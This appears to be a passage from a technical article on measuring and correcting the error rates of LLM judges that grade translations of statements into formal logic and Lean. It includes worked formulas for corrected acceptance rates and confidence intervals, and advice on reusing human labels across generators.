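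These results overlap, cover 15 of the 54 rejections, and differ in strength. A contradictory pair proves that one of two verdicts is wrong, but not which one. A translation can also be unfaithful for a reason the judge didn't give. The matches with human-accepted translations are the strongest evidence, if the people who accepted them were right. For the other 39 rejections, the only evidence is the review.

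Two simple remedies helped little. Counting a rejection only if Claude Sonnet 5 also rejected the translation kept all four real errors, but it also kept 29 of the 50 other rejections. Real errors therefore rose only from 7% to 12% of the rejections. Asking GPT-5.2 to grade each rejected translation five more times left 37 of the 50 other rejections in place, and a majority of the new grades accepted two of the four real errors.

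### Why better generators make rejections less reliable

The reversal does not require the judge to have become worse. Suppose that

- *e* is the share of a generator's compiling translations that are unfaithful,
- *m* is the share of unfaithful translations that the judge misses and accepts, and
- *f* is the share of faithful translations that the judge rejects.

(In earlier formulas, *f* was the share of unfaithful formulas that the judge accepts, which is *m* here.)

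The judge rejects a share 1 − m of the unfaithful translations, so correct rejections make up e(1 − m) of all translations. It also rejects a share *f* of the faithful ones, so false rejections make up (1 − e)f. The share of rejections that are real errors is therefore

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

With *m* and *f* both at 10%, the same judge gives these results on 1,000 translations:

| Unfaithful translations | Unfaithful and rejected | Faithful but rejected | Share of rejections that are real errors |
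|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (30%) | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 100 (10%) | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 (1%) | 9 | 99 | 8% |

Screening for a rare disease has the same problem, since even a good test gives mostly false alarms when hardly anyone tested is ill. In general, the judge's false rejections outnumber the real errors it catches once *e* is below f/(1 − m + f).

The judge's acceptances become more reliable as the generator improves. In the first row of the table, 95% of accepted translations are faithful, compared with 99.9% in the last row. If a team uses the judge to filter the best generator's output, it discards 99 faithful translations to remove 9 errors. Training the generator to avoid what the judge rejects would be worse, because most rejected translations are correct but unusual.

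Zhang and colleagues say their results are consistent with this explanation. GPT-5.2 rejected an estimated 8% of the agent's translations that had no translation error. For the two newest generators, the figure was 11–12%, or 8% counting only rejections found on review to be entirely the judge's error. So the judge's false rejections did not become rarer as the generators improved. The true error rates of Astra and Opus are unknown, because nobody checked the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

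### When the ranking of generators survives

A judge whose rejections are mostly wrong can still rank generators correctly. As in the earlier examples, its errors shrink the gaps between generators but keep their order, provided that *f* and *m* are the same for every generator and add up to less than 1. With both at 10%, the judge accepts 66% of translations from a generator that is right 70% of the time and 89.2%, almost 10 points too few, from one that is right 99% of the time.

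Small differences in *f* or *m* between generators matter little when one generator is far better than the other, as Astra and Opus are far better than single-attempt GPT-5.2. They matter much more when both generators are strong. Suppose that generator P is faithful 99% of the time and generator Q 97%, and that the judge misses 10% of the errors from both. If the judge rejects 12% of P's faithful translations but only 10% of Q's, it accepts 87.2% of all P's translations and 87.6% of all Q's, so it ranks the worse generator higher.

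Differences of this size are realistic, since the estimates of *f* for GPT-5.2 range from 2% on Aristotle's translations to 12% on Opus's, though the Aristotle figure is based on a single rejection. GPT-5.2 accepted the same share of statements from Astra and Opus, but this is weak evidence that the two generators are equally good.

### Correcting the acceptance rate

Human labels can correct a reported acceptance rate. Sensitivity is the share of faithful formulas that the judge accepts, or 1 − f. Specificity is the share of unfaithful ones that it rejects, or 1 − m. The corrected share of faithful formulas is

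(share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the earlier correction for leniency in different terms. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 accepts 70% of a generator's formulas, the corrected share of faithful formulas is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1)/0.75, or 66.7%. To check this with 1,000 formulas, the judge would accept 95% of the 667 faithful ones and 20% of the 333 unfaithful ones, or about 700 in total.

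This judge's raw rate is too high for generators that are faithful less than 80% of the time and too low for those that are faithful more often. The error may therefore change direction as generators improve.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that a confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity, because these come from a limited number of labels. If *p* is the share accepted out of *n* judged formulas, θ the corrected share, q₁ the sensitivity estimated from n₁ faithful formulas, and q₀ the specificity estimated from n₀ unfaithful ones, the variance of θ is approximately

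[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/n₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/n₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

For the example above, with 1,000 judged formulas, the formula gives these approximate 95% intervals:

| Labels used to estimate the judge's errors | Interval around 66.7% |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | 63% to 70% |
| 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful formulas | 60% to 73% |
| 20 faithful and 20 unfaithful formulas | 55% to 79% |

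Ignoring the judge's errors would give an interval of 67% to 73% around the raw 70%, which just excludes the corrected value. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, such uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true value unless the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

With 20 labels of each kind, judging a million formulas instead of 1,000 would barely help, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the labels. It is better to add more labels of the kind that reduces the uncertainty most, and Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing them. For this judge, the rule splits the labels almost equally when the judge accepts 70% of the formulas. If the judge accepts 90%, about 164 of 200 labels should go to faithful formulas.

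Sometimes it is better to skip the judge, have people label a random sample of the new generator's formulas, and report the share that are faithful. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge with its correction gives a more precise estimate than this for the same number of labels. The better the generator, the better the judge has to be. If half of the formulas are faithful and the judge has equal sensitivity and specificity, both must be above about 85%. If 95% of the formulas are faithful, both must be above about 96%.

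### Reusing labels from an older generator

Labels are expensive, so teams want to measure a judge's error rates on one generator and apply them to the next. Lee and colleagues show that correcting for these error rates still works if the new generator is right more or less often than the old one. Methods that assume the share of accepted answers that are right stays fixed give wrong results in this case, because that share depends on how good the generator is. But the correction requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same, and Lee and colleagues warn that differences in answer length or style might change them.

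A new generator that writes correct but unusual formulas breaks this assumption. Suppose the judge's sensitivity was 0.95 on the old generator but is only 0.88 on the new one, while its specificity stays at 0.80. If 95% of the new formulas are faithful, the judge accepts 84.6% of them. Correcting with the old sensitivity raises this only to 86.1%, almost 9 points too low. Correcting with the new sensitivity gives the correct 95%.

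In the biology comparison by Fiedler, reused labels put the wrong model ahead by a wide margin. Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The questions were multiple-choice, so this is not evidence about logic. The table shows the lead that each method gave Gemma 3, with labels from Qwen's answers used to correct both models in the second row:

| Method | Judge: Gemma 4 31B | Judge: Mistral Large |
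|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −11.5 points | −12.7 points |
| Corrected with Qwen's labels | −21.8 points | −33.0 points |
| True difference | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |

The correction made both comparisons worse because it magnified the difference in how the judge treated the two models. Using separate labels for each model removed that problem, but the judges assessed Gemma 3 so poorly that the intervals were very wide. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the interval ran from −64 to +35 points. Another method starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge only to refine the estimate. It ranked the correct model first but overestimated its lead, putting it at 13 to 15 points.

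Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J separately for each generator, with confidence intervals. A large difference in J between generators is a reason not to share labels between them, but sharing can mislead even when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had similar J values for the two generators, 0.64 and 0.67, and their true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. Yet the correction with shared labels put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

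Judges trained for the task have a related problem. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three models to choose the correct answer from two, using mathematics and general knowledge questions. On the mathematics questions, every judge trained on answers from older, weaker generators did worse on answers from newer, stronger ones. Judges trained on the newer answers did better on them and lost little or no accuracy on the older ones. The models were fairly small and the task was not translation into logic, but the results suggest that a team with a limited budget should label the newest generator's output first.

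### When new labels are needed

A new judge needs less work than a new generator because the existing human labels still apply to the formulas. A team can run the new judge on those formulas and measure its error rates again. An update to the same judge also counts as a new judge, and a provider may release it under the same name. The reporting checklist *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) includes the judge's version, the date users accessed it and, for a continuing evaluation, a plan to maintain or retire the judge. Without a record of the version, a team may be unable to tell whether a sudden rise in the acceptance rate comes from a better generator or a more lenient judge.

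For a new generator, the old labels may no longer describe how the judge behaves. Several signs are cheap to check:

- **The judge rejects about as many formulas as its known false-rejection rate.** If *f* and *m* are both 10% and the judge rejects 11% of the new formulas, only about a tenth of those rejections are real errors.
- **The corrected share is impossible.** A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 that accepts 97% of formulas gives a corrected share of 103%. A small excess can be chance, but a large one means that the old error rates no longer apply.
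- **The judge contradicts itself more often.** A solver can find equivalent formulas from the old and new generators, and the team can count how often the judge accepts only one of them.
- **Two judges disagree more than they did on the old generator.** This does not show which judge has changed its behaviour, but it does show which formulas people should look at.

For mathematics problems with a single answer, Lean can also find some of a new generator's errors without a judge. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) substitute different answers into the same formal statement and try to prove each version. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the statement must be unfaithful. For example, one problem asks how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The Lean version requires only that the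 answer divide 12, so both 3 and 6 are provable.

This test flagged 1.8% of the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol translated and 6.1% of the statements from three open-weight models. These are minimum error rates, since a wrong statement can still have only one provable answer. The flagged statements can also be used to test a judge. When Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra judged 225 of them, both called 17 (8%) faithful and changed their verdicts only after being told that Lean had accepted two answers. A team could run its own judge on flagged statements from a new generator to see whether the judge misses more errors of this kind than before, but this would not test it on other kinds of error.

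If the signs point to a problem, the new labels should cover both accepted and rejected formulas. A random sample of 100 formulas from a generator that is wrong 1% of the time would contain about one error, far too few to measure specificity. Suppose instead that the judge accepts 900 of 1,000 new formulas and people label 50 accepted and 50 rejected ones. If 49 of the accepted formulas and 45 of the rejected ones are faithful, the generator's true share is about

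0.9 × 49/50 + 0.1 × 45/50 = 97.2%.

This estimate needs no assumptions about how the judge treated earlier generators. It also shows that 90% of the rejections are false, so the team should stop treating a rejection as an error. The estimate is weakest in the accepted group, where a single mislabelled formula would move it by 1.8 points, so most additional labels should go to accepted formulas.
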